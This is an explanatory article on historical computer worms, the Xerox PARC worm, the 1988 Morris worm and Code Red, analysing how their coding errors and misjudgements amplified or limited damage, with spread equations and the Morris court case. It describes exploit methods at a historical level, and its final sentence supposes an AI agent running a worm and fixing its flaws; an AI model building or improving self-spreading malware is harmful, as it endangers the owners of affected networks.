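# Computer worms that did more harm than their authors intended because of programming errors

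## What a computer worm is, and the first one that went wrong

A computer worm is a program that copies itself to other computers over a network without a person's help. People have written worms out of curiosity, for money and as weapons. Several of the best known did far more harm than their authors wanted, because the code contained a mistake or nobody had thought to include a limit. In the earliest well-documented case, around 1980, a small test program left running overnight crashed about a hundred computers at a Xerox research laboratory in California.

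### Terms

Security researchers often use a narrower definition. *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) defines a worm as a program that spreads by exploiting security or policy flaws in widely used services. That fits most of the famous worms since 1988, but not the Xerox program, which ran only on machines that accepted it. A virus inserts itself into another program or file. According to a definition in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, it cannot run until that program runs. Weaver and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between worms and viruses is not sharp, because some malicious programs hide inside ordinary network use and don't need anyone to open a file.

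A host is a computer on which a worm runs or could run. A worm's vulnerable population is all the hosts it can infect, such as every web server with the same unrepaired flaw. Most worms get into hosts with an exploit, which is input that makes faulty software run an intruder's code. A common kind, the buffer overflow, sends a program more data than it has reserved memory for, and the surplus overwrites values that control what the program does next. Weaver and colleagues attributed roughly half of the major security flaws of the previous twenty years to this and related techniques.

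A worm has to find a host before it can infect it. The simplest method is scanning, which means trying network addresses one after another, in order or at random. Most attempts find no vulnerable machine, but scanning requires no prior knowledge of the network. Some worms instead read the addresses of other machines from files on the host they just infected.

A worm's payload is whatever it does on a host besides spreading. A payload may erase files, relay spam, or add the host to a botnet, a set of infected computers controlled by one operator. The operator of a large botnet can direct all of its hosts to flood a single target with traffic. This causes a denial of service, in which the target is unusable because it is overloaded or has crashed.

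According to Weaver and colleagues, worms by far most commonly have no payload, or one that does not work. A worm without a working payload can still do serious harm, because copying and scanning consume processor time and network capacity. SQL Slammer, a 2003 worm, had no malicious payload, yet CAIDA, a research group that measures internet traffic, found that it caused considerable harm by overloading networks.

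Weaver and colleagues also point out that a bug in the spreading code usually stops a worm from spreading, while a bug in the payload does not. This biases the historical record toward errors that amplify harm. Errors that limit harm are probably much more common than the known cases suggest, since analysts seldom study a worm that stops spreading after its first few hosts.

### How fast a worm grows

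Most accounts of worm growth start from an equation that biologists use for epidemics. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) applied it to Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001. In the equation, N is the size of the vulnerable population, i is the share of it already infected, and K is the number of new infections that an infected host causes per unit of time at the start, when almost every vulnerable host it finds is still uninfected.

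During a short interval dt, each of the N·i infected hosts finds K·dt vulnerable hosts. Only a share 1 − i of these are still clean, so the number of new infections is N·i·K(1 − i)·dt. Dividing by N and by dt gives the logistic equation:

di/dt = K i(1 − i)

Its solution is an S-shaped curve, i(t) = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T))), where T is the time when half of the population is infected. Growth in absolute terms is slow at first, peaks at T, and then slows as more attempts reach hosts that already have the worm.

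Early in an outbreak i is tiny, so 1 − i is close to 1 and the equation reduces to di/dt = K i. This is exponential growth, in which the infected share is multiplied by e^(Kt) after a time t. The share doubles when e^(Kt) = 2, so the doubling time is ln 2 / K, or about 0.69 / K.

For the July outbreak, Staniford and colleagues fitted a K of 1.8 per hour to one organization's records of incoming probes. That gives a doubling time of 0.69 / 1.8 = 0.385 hours, or 23 minutes, and at that rate a single infected server becomes about 1,300 in four hours. This estimate is rough, and CAIDA puts Code Red's doubling time at about 37 minutes, which corresponds to a K of 1.1. Slammer spread much faster, with a doubling time that CAIDA (2003) estimated at 8.5 seconds.

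For a worm that scans at random, K is the number of addresses a host tries per hour multiplied by the share of all addresses that belong to vulnerable hosts. The worm's author sets the scanning rate in code but can only guess at the share of vulnerable hosts. Because growth compounds, a wrong guess can greatly change how far the worm spreads. If K had been 3.6 instead of 1.8, the worm would have spread in the same four hours from one server to most of the roughly 360,000 that Code Red eventually infected, by Weaver and colleagues' count. An author who expects to watch a worm spread slowly and step in if necessary may be too late even before the first complaint arrives.

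The equation holds only under assumptions that Staniford and colleagues list. The worm picks its targets with a working, properly seeded random number generator (the seed is the starting value that fixes the generator's sequence). Infecting a host again does not speed up the spread. An infected host stays infected, and K is the same for every host, whatever its processor or network connection. Real worms have violated all of these assumptions, often because of a mistake in the code, which has made some outbreaks worse and others milder.

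### What an author intends, and how the program departs from it

A worm's author may intend to enter other people's machines, to spread the program widely, and to do damage, but none of these intentions implies the next. American law came to treat entry and damage separately. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit upheld the conviction of Robert Tappan Morris, author of the 1988 internet worm, on proof that he had meant to enter the machines, without proof that he had meant to harm them. In most of the cases from Morris onward, the author wanted the worm to enter machines and spread but did not intend the damage.

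It is hard to write a worm that spreads widely without doing damage. It has to run on thousands of machines its author has never seen, alongside unfamiliar software, and leave no noticeable trace on any of them. Nobody has a private test network of that size, so the first full test is usually the release.

A program can behave differently from what its author wanted in several ways. Suppose someone writes a worm and wants it to stop after it reaches 50 hosts.

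- If the author writes the comparison the wrong way round, so that the worm never stops, that is an error: the code does not do what its author meant.
- If the author never writes a stopping rule at all, that is an omission.
- If the author tells each copy to stop after infecting 50 hosts, and forgets that every one of those hosts will go on to infect 50 more, that is a misjudgement. The code works exactly as written, with effects that the author did not foresee.

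The distinction matters for prevention because careful testing on a few machines will often expose an error but is much less likely to expose an omission. A missing limit makes no difference until the program reaches the scale where the limit would have applied. A misjudgement can survive even a line-by-line review, because the code does what its author intended. Incidents often combine all of these, and sometimes, as at Xerox, the people involved never established which one started the trouble.

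### The Xerox PARC worm

John Shoch and Jon Hupp worked at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), which had more than 100 Altos, early single-user computers, connected by an Ethernet local network. The abstract of *Notes on the "Worm" programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1980), dated May 1980, describes their experiments. Most people cite the article published two years later, *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982). The name "worm" comes from the self-perpetuating "tapeworm" program in John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975).

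In the early 1970s, Bob Thomas of Bolt Beranek and Newman wrote Creeper, a program that moved from one computer to another over the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. Ray Tomlinson then wrote a version that sometimes copied itself, and a program named Reaper found the copies and logged them out. Shoch and Hupp mention no mishap with either program.

The two researchers wanted their worms to do useful work. Most of the Altos stood idle at night, running a routine memory test, and the researchers hoped to use them as one large computer with a hundred processors. They used "worm" to mean a computation spread over several machines, and called the part on each machine a segment. Later versions displayed a cartoon of the day on screens around the building, made wake-up telephone calls, computed frames of an animation in parallel, and tested the network connections among as many as 120 machines.

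To spread, a segment sent short inquiries to other Altos, starting from its own host number and working upward through the addresses. If a machine was idle, its memory test replied that it was free. The segment then asked that machine to restart over the network in the normal way, but to load the new program from the segment. Nothing could take over an Alto that was running another program, because the design provided no way to force a restart from outside.

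The segments regularly sent each other status reports. If one stopped reporting for long enough, the others treated it as failed, removed it from their lists, and assigned one machine to find a replacement. A user could therefore reclaim an Alto at any time by restarting it without ending the computation, because the worm would start a new segment on another machine. But any fault that killed new segments would also trigger a search for more machines.

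One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines, just to test its control mechanism. The next morning they found dozens of Altos apparently crashed. The worm seems to have been causing the crashes. When somebody restarted the memory test on one of the Altos, the machine ran briefly and reported that it was idle. The worm then loaded its program onto the machine, which crashed again. Because the worm was still short of a segment, it kept searching for another machine.

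The two researchers suspected that a copy of the program had become corrupted as it moved between machines, so that its start-up code no longer ran properly. They called this speculation. Their explanation is plausible because a new segment normally received its copy of the program from the sending machine's memory, which was a convenient way to pass on current data, rather than from a master file. Damage to one running copy could therefore have spread to every machine it recruited.

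If the suspicion was right, the crashed Altos never became working segments and did not spread the worm, so the number of sources stayed small. The damage then probably grew steadily instead of doubling, which the logistic equation does not describe. Exponential growth makes a worm hard to outrun on the internet, but this one reached nearly every machine without it, because there were only a hundred or so and the worm ran all night with nobody watching.

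Stopping the worm by hand would have been awkward, because the surviving segments could have been on any machine in a large building and some of the rooms were locked that morning. But Shoch and Hupp had vaguely worried about something like this beforehand, and had built an emergency escape into the worm. They used a separate control program to send a special packet over the network with a command for every running segment to stop, whatever else it was doing. All of the segments stopped, leaving what Shoch and Hupp described as "100 dead machines scattered around the building".

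The escape worked partly by luck. It was part of the same program that had apparently been damaged, but the instructions that handled the stop packet were still intact. Slightly different damage might have left segments that crashed other machines and did not respond to the stop packet.

If a corrupted copy did start the trouble, the original fault was not in the code Shoch and Hupp had written. But judging by its behavior that night, the worm apparently did not check that a copy was intact before running it, or stop trying new machines after several in a row had failed. Either safeguard would probably have limited the damage to a handful of machines instead of a hundred.

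The researchers also found ways in which a worm could grow too large because of wrong assumptions about the network, even when its code ran as written. If machine A could send to machine B but not receive from it, the two might have conflicting information about whether a segment was missing, and one would search for an unneeded replacement. If someone briefly disconnected the repeater in the middle of an Ethernet cable, a two-segment worm would be split in half. Each half would treat the other as lost and add a new segment, leaving two worms on the repaired network.

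Shoch and Hupp responded by having the segments exchange more information and check it more thoroughly. A segment that kept failing to receive reports was programmed to treat itself as faulty and shut down. They also wrote a "worm watcher", a separate program that monitored the network, kept a log, and could shrink or stop a worm that grew beyond set limits. Up to 120 machines might try to reload the memory test from one server at the same moment after the network tests, so they had each machine wait for a random interval first. After the initial test period, the worms ran without faults, one of them for more than a month.

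The worm watcher came after the bad night, but other safeguards were already in place, which is why a fault that reached nearly every machine did so little harm. To win their colleagues' trust, the researchers had given the worm programs no code for writing to a disk, and they never found a case in which a worm had tried to write to one. A crashed Alto needed only a restart. All the machines were of one type and in one building, so the worst possible outcome was known in advance and not very bad.

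Later worm authors gave up most of these safeguards when they chose to enter machines without permission. An exploit bypasses the consent that the Altos' design required. Once a worm is on the open internet, its author cannot count the copies, inspect the machines running them, or walk over and restart those machines. Some later worms had built-in limits. Code Red switched itself off at a set hour, but Staniford and colleagues report that infected hosts with inaccurate clocks kept it alive until it could spread again. A timer also has to be set before anyone knows what will go wrong, whereas the PARC researchers could send their packet when they saw the crashed machines.

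Secrecy makes a stop command harder to provide, too. Shoch and Hupp had good reason to build one, since they wanted control and had nothing to hide. If an intruder builds a command that halts every copy, defenders may discover it and use it. According to the Second Circuit, Morris deliberately made his worm difficult for other programmers to kill. When it spread faster than he expected, he and a friend sent an anonymous message telling system operators how to stop it, but the message got through too late because the worm had clogged the network.

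## The Morris worm of 1988: a reinfection check that failed

Robert Tappan Morris began writing his worm in October 1988, as a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell University. According to the Second Circuit, his goal was to demonstrate that security on computer networks was inadequate. He wanted the worm to spread widely without drawing attention, and to use so little processor time that it would not disrupt anyone's work. On 2 November he released it from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to hide that it came from Cornell. By midnight it was overloading machines across the United States, mainly because of a fault in its reinfection check, which tested whether a host was already running the worm.

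### How the worm traveled

The best technical accounts come from people who fought the outbreak. Spafford (1989), in *The Internet Worm*, described the program's operation step by step. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, went through it routine by routine, using source code that their team at MIT had reconstructed from a captured copy. (They called it a virus, although it fits the definition of a worm.)

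The worm ran on two kinds of computer, Sun 3 workstations and larger VAX machines, both with versions of the Unix operating system derived from work at the University of California, Berkeley. It had several ways in:

- Sendmail, the usual program for passing on electronic mail, had a testing mode that accepted commands in place of a recipient's address. Many sites had left this mode switched on.
- The finger service, which gave out information about a machine's users, had a buffer overflow.
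- Many machines kept lists of other machines whose users could log in without a password.
- The worm guessed passwords, starting with variations on each user's name and going on to a built-in list of 432 words and then the system's own dictionary. Some sites reported that it quickly broke more than half of their passwords.

The worm found new hosts mostly by reading names and addresses from files and network tables on the machine it had just entered. It then sent the target machine a 99-line program, which the target compiled and ran to fetch the rest of the worm. Because neighboring machines tend to list each other, copies kept returning to hosts that already had the worm.

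Some gaps in the program limited the number of machines it could infect. The finger attack worked only on VAX machines, although according to Spafford a programmer could have written a Sun version within hours. The worm also contained routines for guessing addresses on nearby networks, but Eichin and Rochlis never saw it attack a randomly generated address in their tests and concluded that these routines probably did not work.

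### What administrators saw on 2 and 3 November

The earliest record of the worm is from a Cornell machine shortly after 5 p.m. Eastern time. By 9 p.m. it had reached Stanford, and by midnight Berkeley, Princeton, the University of Maryland and the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) assembles an hour-by-hour record from mail and other reports, which shows what repeated infection did to individual machines. The record gives load averages, which count the processes waiting for their turn on a machine's processor. A gateway, a machine that connects one network to another, normally had a load below 10 outside working hours. The worm entered a gateway at the University of Utah at 11:49 p.m., and within an hour the gateway's load reached 100. Princeton's main computer crashed at a load of 68.

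Few administrators recognized the cause at first. Staff at MIT's Media Lab took the worm for "a local runaway program", killed the processes, and went out for dinner. At Purdue, Spafford found machines so overloaded that he could not read his mail, which included a warning about the worm. He suspected a recurring hardware fault and asked for a restart. MIT's Statistics Center spent hours cleaning its machines, but they infected each other again.

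Many sites responded by shutting off mail or disconnecting from the network. Disconnecting protected a site, but shutting off mail alone did not, because the worm had other ways in. Both measures also cut administrators off from the people working out how to stop it. Eichin and Rochlis called the mail shutdowns a serious mistake and reported delays of up to twenty hours for some critical messages.

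Morris's friend Andy Sudduth of Harvard posted their anonymous warning at 3:34 a.m. on 3 November, but it took more than a day to reach most readers. The Second Circuit blamed a clogged network, but Eichin and Rochlis traced the delay to one mail relay that was out of service for most of the crisis. The warning would have been useful because it told administrators to turn off or repair the finger service, and almost nobody else knew at that hour that the worm was exploiting it. One Berkeley researcher worked out the finger attack around 8 a.m., but his message to colleagues went unread until the crisis was over. Other groups understood the attack only that evening, some fifteen hours after Sudduth's posting.

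Berkeley programmers published a first repair for sendmail before 6 a.m. on 3 November, and repairs for the remaining flaws followed that night. By the evening of 4 November the worm had mostly disappeared, although network monitors recorded stray infection attempts until early December.

### How many hosts, and at what cost

The best-known figure, 6,000 infected hosts, came from a television interview. On the evening of 3 November, MIT staff told a local crew that the internet had 60,000 hosts and that the worm had infected perhaps 10 percent of the 2,000 hosts at MIT. *With Microscope and Tweezers* calls the 10 percent "a pure guess". Some reporters explained that they had applied this percentage to the whole internet, and others wrote without explanation that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines.

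Other estimates are lower and no more certain. The National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988), which records a meeting of researchers and officials six days after the outbreak, gives about 1,000 infected hosts at around 4 a.m. on 3 November. Spafford put the final share at less than 5 percent of the internet, or fewer than 3,000 hosts. Seeley (1989), in *A Tour of the Worm*, wrote only of "hundreds or thousands". But a Stanford administrator reported that the worm reached most of the campus's roughly 2,500 Unix machines. If he was right, Stanford alone had more than 1,250 infections, which is hard to reconcile with the lowest estimates.

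It was hard to count the infected hosts accurately afterwards, because the worm deleted its own files and restarting a machine removed the running copies. Many sites had also kept too few records to establish when the infection arrived or where it came from. The evidence supports only a range of roughly one thousand to six thousand hosts.

Estimates of cost are even less reliable. The Second Circuit put the cost at $200 to more than $53,000 per site and gave no total. Much of the expense came from responding to the worm and had little to do with how many machines a site had lost. At the Ballistic Research Laboratory, the worm attacked only one or two hosts, but staff spent an estimated 500 hours on the incident. Any national total that multiplies the number of hosts by an average cost is therefore close to meaningless.

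The worm caused denial of service, lost working time for administrators, and disruption from sites disconnecting. Nearly all of this harm resulted from the number of copies running on each host. The worm had no destructive payload, erased no data, and left nothing behind to do damage later.

### The reinfection check, step by step

Morris understood the danger of multiple copies. According to the Second Circuit, he knew they would make the worm easier to detect and could eventually crash a machine, and he wrote the check to prevent this. Spafford and Eichin and Rochlis describe how it worked once a new copy had started on a host:

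1. One time in seven, at random, the new copy skipped the check entirely.
2. Otherwise it tried to connect to a fixed port, a numbered connection point, on its own machine. An earlier copy was supposed to be listening there. If there was no answer, or if any error occurred, the new copy acted as though the host were clean and tried to become the listener itself.
3. If an earlier copy answered, the two exchanged fixed numbers, a simple form of password, so that each could tell that the other was really the worm.
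4. Each copy then sent the other a random number, and both added the two together. An even sum meant that the new copy had to quit, and an odd sum meant that the old one did.
5. The copy that lost this coin toss set an internal variable called "pleasequit" and went on running. It stopped only after it had collected lists of hosts and users, tried the obvious passwords on every account, and tried ten words from its built-in list.

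Because of the delay in the last step, a host could be running many copies that were all due to quit. Six sevenths of new copies went through the check, and each check marked one copy to quit. If 30 new copies arrived on a host each hour and a marked copy took half an hour to stop, about 13 marked copies would be running at any moment, even if every check worked perfectly. Those copies also kept attacking other machines until they stopped.

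The checks often failed, too. If several copies reached a clean host within about 5 to 20 seconds of each other, each checked for a listener before any of them had become one. One copy then took the port. The others failed to get it, did not try again, and kept running where no later check could find them. If several copies reached a host that already had a listener, and the listener lost the toss to one of them, it closed its port. The rest then lost their connections and kept running too.

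Heavy load also made the check fail. Two copies had about ten seconds to exchange their random numbers, and a busy machine could easily miss that limit. The program treated a missed deadline like any other error, so the new copy kept running. The check was therefore least reliable on machines that already had many copies, and each failure added another copy that slowed the machine further. Each new arrival also added to the load before the check began, because the host had to compile and link programs.

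### The one-in-seven rule

The sources disagree about how the one-in-seven rule worked. The Second Circuit wrote that the worm queried each computer for an existing copy and stayed away if the response was "yes", except that it copied itself anyway on every seventh "yes". Spafford found that one worm in seven never checked for other copies and became "immortal". Eichin and Rochlis likewise wrote that a new copy had a one-in-seven chance of not testing for another.

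The two technical analyses are better evidence of what the program did, because they rest on the code. The court was summarizing a trial record for a legal purpose, and its version gets the order of events wrong, since the new copy was already running on the host when it made the check. But the court gives the reason for the rule, which the code could not show. Morris worried that administrators would program their computers to answer "yes" falsely to keep the worm out. Spafford had guessed much the same motive.

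The two versions lead to the same arithmetic if everything else works. In the court's version, a host starts with one copy, and every seventh later contact adds another. After k contacts it holds about

1 + k/7

copies, so 70 contacts give 1 + 10 = 11. In the version that Spafford found, one seventh of the arriving copies skip the check and stay for good. Each of the others meets the listener, and one of the two eventually quits, which leaves the number unchanged. The average gain per contact is again one seventh.

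Failed checks increase the number of copies on a host. If a fraction f of the checks fail, each contact adds 1/7 + 6f/7 copies on average. If half fail, each contact adds an average of 4/7 of a copy, and 70 contacts leave 41 copies instead of 11. If all fail, every contact adds a copy and the host ends up with 71.

One machine in the University of Chicago's physics department logged more than 225 infection attempts from Cornell between midnight and 7:30 a.m., or about 30 an hour. If each attempt had put a new copy on the machine, subject to the reinfection check, the one-in-seven rule alone would have left about 33 copies by morning.

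Choosing a different number would not have fixed the rule. If the worm ignores the check with any fixed probability p, a host holds about 1 + pk copies after k contacts, and this grows without limit as long as p is greater than zero. A smaller p only makes it take longer. At the Chicago rate of 30 contacts an hour, with every check working, a host would reach 11 copies as follows:

| Chance of ignoring the check | Contacts needed for 11 copies | Time at 30 contacts an hour |
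|---|---|---|
| 1 in 7 | 70 | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| 1 in 70 | 700 | about 23 hours |
| 1 in 700 | 7,000 | about 10 days |

The table assumes a constant rate of contacts, but each extra copy raises the rate because it also attacks other machines. Suppose that every vulnerable host already has the worm, that the average host runs m copies, and that each copy makes a contacts per hour. The average host then receives a·m contacts an hour and gains p·a·m copies. The number of copies per host therefore grows exponentially, as the number of infected hosts did at the start of the outbreak, with a doubling time of 0.69/(p·a) hours. If p is one seventh and each copy makes one contact an hour, the number of copies doubles about every five hours. Changing the seven to seventy lengthens the doubling time to two days, but the growth is still exponential. In practice a machine slows down as it fills up,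 so the growth eventually levels off, but by then the machine is barely usable.

Morris also expected shutdowns to limit the number of copies, because the worm did not survive them and he thought each machine would shut down every week or two. With weekly restarts and c contacts a day, a host gains 7c/7 = c extra copies before the count returns to zero. That is one extra copy at one contact a day, which hardly anyone would notice, but 720 at 30 contacts an hour. The rule was therefore reasonable for the reinfection rate Morris apparently had in mind, and the Second Circuit concluded that restarts would have kept copies from accumulating if he had estimated that rate correctly. A much smaller probability might have kept many machines from overloading before their next restart. But it could not have prevented overload on a machine that stayed on, and a restarted machine with the same flaws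 could be reinfected immediately.

A limit based on the number of copies already present would have worked better. For example, a new copy could have counted the others and quit if it found more than two. Defenders could have tried to exploit that rule by running fake copies, which Morris wanted to guard against. He therefore accepted a definite risk of overload to protect the worm from a countermeasure that might never come. Eichin and Rochlis did not include a false "yes" in their list of the defenses people tried. The closest was an attempt to set "pleasequit" from outside, which did almost nothing because a copy obeyed it only after a delay. One of the simplest defenses that worked was to create a directory with the same name as a file the worm needed to write.

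Spafford considered the one-in-seven rule the likely primary cause of the overload. Eichin and Rochlis put more weight on the timing faults and the delayed exit. The arithmetic suggests that both were necessary to explain a load of 100 within an hour, since the rule by itself would have needed some 700 contacts to leave that many copies. (Load also includes other processes, such as the compilers that each new infection started, so it is not an exact count of worms.)

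The one-in-seven rule was a misjudgement, while the timing faults were errors in the code. Eichin and Rochlis could reproduce the failure in a small test setup with a program that only performed the check. Morris could have done the same before the release. According to Cornell's mail logs, he tested the sendmail attack repeatedly from 19 October. But the program that carried the worm onto new machines apparently did not appear until 2 November, the day of the release. Morris seems to have tested how the worm broke into machines much more thoroughly than what it did once inside.

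The errors made the worm more harmful to each host but shortened the outbreak. A worm that put less load on its hosts might have stayed on thousands of machines for weeks, but this one slowed them so much that people began looking for a cause within hours. Eichin and Rochlis considered the reinfection faults critical to the worm's failure. Overloading also slowed its spread, according to the National Computer Security Center. In March 2026, a similar fault exposed malware hidden in LiteLLM, a software library.

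### The message that never reached Berkeley

Another bug in the worm did no damage. After roughly one infection in fifteen, the worm tried to send a single byte to a machine at Berkeley called ernie. It opened a channel for sending data over an established connection, but then used the command for sending separate packets, so the attempt failed every time. According to Eichin and Rochlis, the computer would have reported an error on each attempt, but the worm's code did not check for one.

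Nobody has established what the message was for. The byte had no set content, but any message would have revealed the address of the machine that sent it. Spafford suggested that the author might have planned to run a monitoring program on ernie to collect those addresses, or might have wanted to throw suspicion on people at Berkeley. He found no evidence of a monitoring program.

If Morris planned to monitor the outbreak, he lost his only means of counting infections because of the bug. With one report for every fifteen infections, he could have multiplied the reports by fifteen to estimate the total and track its growth. A count would not have let him stop the worm, though, because it had no stop command, unlike the Xerox PARC worm, which researchers could halt in every segment with one packet.

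### What did Morris intend?

For months after the outbreak, Morris made no public statement, and people inferred his motives from the code. Many defended him, saying he had been trying a harmless experiment or wanted to show how poor security was. The president of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society in the field, called the worm a prank. Others suggested it was an unconscious act of revenge against his father, chief scientist of the National Computer Security Center.

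Spafford objected that all of this was speculation. He accepted that the program had no code to damage a system, and that such a capable programmer could easily have added some. But he pointed out that it had no mechanism to halt its spread, tried to avoid capture, and needed a complicated set of instructions to start. He therefore thought the author had probably released it deliberately and meant it to spread widely. He warned that the absence of damage might have been an accident, and that the author might have intended to clog the internet, as the worm did. In his later account, he added that comments in Morris's code, as described in a Cornell report, suggested "even more sinister possibilities".

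Some evidence suggested that the worm was unfinished. It could transfer up to 20 files but used only three, which led to speculation that a more extensive version was on the way. The author had also left meaningful names on its internal routines, which made it easier for others to understand. Eichin and Rochlis thought this lent some credence to the idea of a premature release. A premature release would be equally consistent with a harmless experiment and a plan to do harm later.

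The reinfection check is the best evidence that Morris did not want to clog the network. If he had, he would have had no reason to write one, or to make the worm spend much of its time idle so that it would not burden the host. The warning that he and Sudduth sent during the outbreak is also consistent with his having lost control of the program, although he could have regretted the consequences of something he did on purpose. Together, the check and the warning make the Second Circuit's account, in which Morris wanted the worm to spread widely without being noticed, considerably more likely than deliberate disruption.

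Spafford was cautious because, he argued, excusing a release on a claim of harmless intent would do little to discourage the next one. Cornell took a similar view of Morris's conduct, though not of his motive. It called his actions unethical and suspended him for at least a year.

### United States v. Morris

A federal jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The relevant provision covered anyone who "intentionally accesses a Federal interest computer without authorization" and by doing so damages information or prevents authorized use, causing others at least $1,000 in losses in a year. The judge sentenced him to three years of probation and 400 hours of community service, and ordered him to pay a $10,050 fine and the costs of his supervision.

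On appeal, Morris argued that the word "intentionally" applied to the damage as well as the access. The government would then have had to prove that he meant to stop people from using their computers, and the evidence about the reinfection check would have helped him. The government argued that the word applied only to the access.

The Second Circuit found the grammar inconclusive, so it looked at how Congress had changed the law. The equivalent 1984 provision had put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage. In 1986 Congress replaced it with "intentionally", placed only before the access. The court took this as a sign that Congress no longer required any particular state of mind about the damage.

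The purpose of the change supported the same reading. Congress had chosen the stricter word to protect people who got into someone else's files by accident, so its concern was with access. A Senate report explained that the law should not reach "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. Under this reading, the offense required intentional access but not intent to cause damage, so a person who broke in on purpose was responsible for damage he never intended.

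Morris had some support in the legislative record. The same Senate report described the provision as aimed at people who intentionally alter, damage or destroy data, and a House committee called it a "malicious damage" felony. He also argued that other parts of the statute stated a mental requirement twice because they used two different standards and Congress had to spell out both. The court found this plausible, but it did not fit the 1984 provision, which had repeated the same standard. The judges treated the committees' remarks as isolated language, outweighed by the provision's wording and history.

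Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his authorized access, because he had legitimate accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley and could properly send mail to other machines on the network. The court rejected this because he had used holes in sendmail and the finger service to get into computers where he had no account, rather than using either program for anything related to its purpose. The worm's password guessing also supported the conclusion that his access was unauthorized.

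The decision meant that the faults in the reinfection check gave Morris no defense under this provision. The prosecution did not have to show that he had been careless about the overload. A worm author who intentionally enters other people's computers can therefore be liable for harm caused by a programming mistake.

### The founding of CERT

The outbreak also revealed that nobody was in charge of responding. Administrators exchanged repairs with people they happened to know, often by telephone. At the post-mortem meeting on 8 November, participants agreed that this informal network of Unix experts was almost the only reason the worm had stopped so quickly. The National Computer Security Center published their recommendations, which included a coordination center that sites could reach at any hour and a response team with specialists ready to analyze malicious code. They also wanted telephone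 lines for emergency announcements, because in November the repairs had traveled over the same network the worm was attacking.

The meeting did not create such a center. On 29 November, an intruder used an unrelated flaw to break into a machine on Milnet, the military part of the internet. Officials cut Milnet's links to the Arpanet and called the disconnection a test, which caused two days of confusion and rumor. According to Spafford, this second incident, so soon after the worm, prompted the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency to establish the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University.

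CERT's job was to coordinate the response to security emergencies on the Arpanet and Milnet. Spafford welcomed it but had doubts about its scope and staffing. Its charter did not cover every network connected to the internet, and he worried that separate teams on those networks might compete for information instead of sharing it. CERT was also recruiting its technical volunteers from federal agencies and government-funded laboratories. It had apparently made little or no effort to recruit from industry or from university computing departments, where people had worked out how to stop the worm.

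## Code Red and Witty: errors that held worms back

The faulty reinfection check made the Morris worm more harmful, but a fault in the first version of Code Red slowed that worm's spread in July 2001. Code Red attacked Microsoft's web server software, IIS, and every copy of the first version tried the same addresses in the same order. Less than a week later, somebody released a version without that fault, which infected more than 359,000 hosts in under 14 hours. The two releases come close to a natural experiment, because they used the same exploit against the same vulnerable population.

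### One address list for every copy

The security company eEye disclosed the flaw in IIS on 18 June 2001, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. The worm began to spread on 12 July (Moore, Shannon and Brown, 2002, *Code-Red*), and eEye received logs of its attacks the next day. On each infected server it started a hundred threads (parts of a program that run side by side), and nearly all of them looked for new hosts at addresses from a random number generator.

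Two random number generators with the same seed produce the same numbers, and the author had given every thread a fixed seed. The threads on one server had different seeds, but every server used the same set, so the seventh thread, for example, tried the same addresses on every server.

Suppose ten copies of a worm are running, each copy tries 100 addresses an hour, and one address in a hundred belongs to a vulnerable host. If every copy has its own list, the ten copies try 1,000 different addresses in the first hour and infect about ten hosts. The twenty copies then infect about twenty more in the second hour. If all ten share one list, they try the same 100 addresses and find the same vulnerable host. The new copy on that host starts at the top of the list and stays behind the original ten, so every vulnerable machine it finds already has the worm.

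| Hours | Copies, separate lists | Copies, one shared list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 11 |
| 2 | 40 | 12 |
| 5 | 320 | 15 |
| 10 | 10,240 | 20 |

The number of copies doubles every hour with separate lists, as long as uninfected hosts remain plentiful, but rises by only one an hour with a shared list, however many copies are running. In the logistic equation, K is zero for every copy except those furthest down the list.

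Moore and colleagues found traces of the shared list in their records. They used a network telescope, a large block of unused addresses on which researchers record whatever traffic arrives. Theirs covered 1/256 of all internet addresses. Hosts with the first version all probed the same 23 addresses in the block within fifteen minutes of infection. When the researchers rebuilt the generator from the worm's code and ran it, they got the same 23. The first three infected hosts they had seen were not on any thread's list, so they concluded that the worm's author had probably broken into those machines separately to start the outbreak.

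Alet (2001), a web administrator, saw the same pattern in his logs. In *Full analysis of the .ida "Code Red" worm*, a discussion on the Bugtraq security mailing list, he described checking them on 20 July for about twenty neighboring addresses. Most had received around 20 attacks, but one had received more than 3,500, from 2,150 different hosts. The second version can account for the attacks on most addresses, since 359,000 hosts each sending 11 probes a second, the rate Moore and colleagues observed, would hit any given address about 26 times in eight hours. The other address was presumably on the first version's list, which suggests that this version had reached some 2,000 hosts.

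That is more than the toy example would predict. Staniford and colleagues fitted a K of 1.8 per hour to the July outbreak, and at that rate a worm spreading only as fast as one server could scan would have gained only about 260 hosts in six days. But when all copies share a list, the worm advances as fast as its fastest copy, and some servers could probably scan much faster than the average.

### The corrected version

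The second version appeared at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July and used a different random-number seed on each host. At its peak it infected more than 2,000 hosts a minute. Moore and colleagues fitted a curve to their data with an initial growth rate (K) of 1.6 per hour, which gives a doubling time of 26 minutes. Other estimates are 23 and 37 minutes.

Moore and colleagues describe the two versions as identical apart from the seed, but Staniford and colleagues write that the second also stopped defacing websites and gained a payload for attacking the White House website. Neither change would have made the worm find hosts hundreds of times faster, so the seed is still by far the best explanation for the difference.

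Security researchers had publicly described the fixed seed before the second release. It is unclear whether the person who corrected it had read their analyses or was the original author. The correction was small, and whoever made it could reuse an exploit that already worked. An error that limits a worm therefore protects people only until somebody fixes it. A person had to fix this one, but a worm run by an AI agent might be able to correct its own mistakes.

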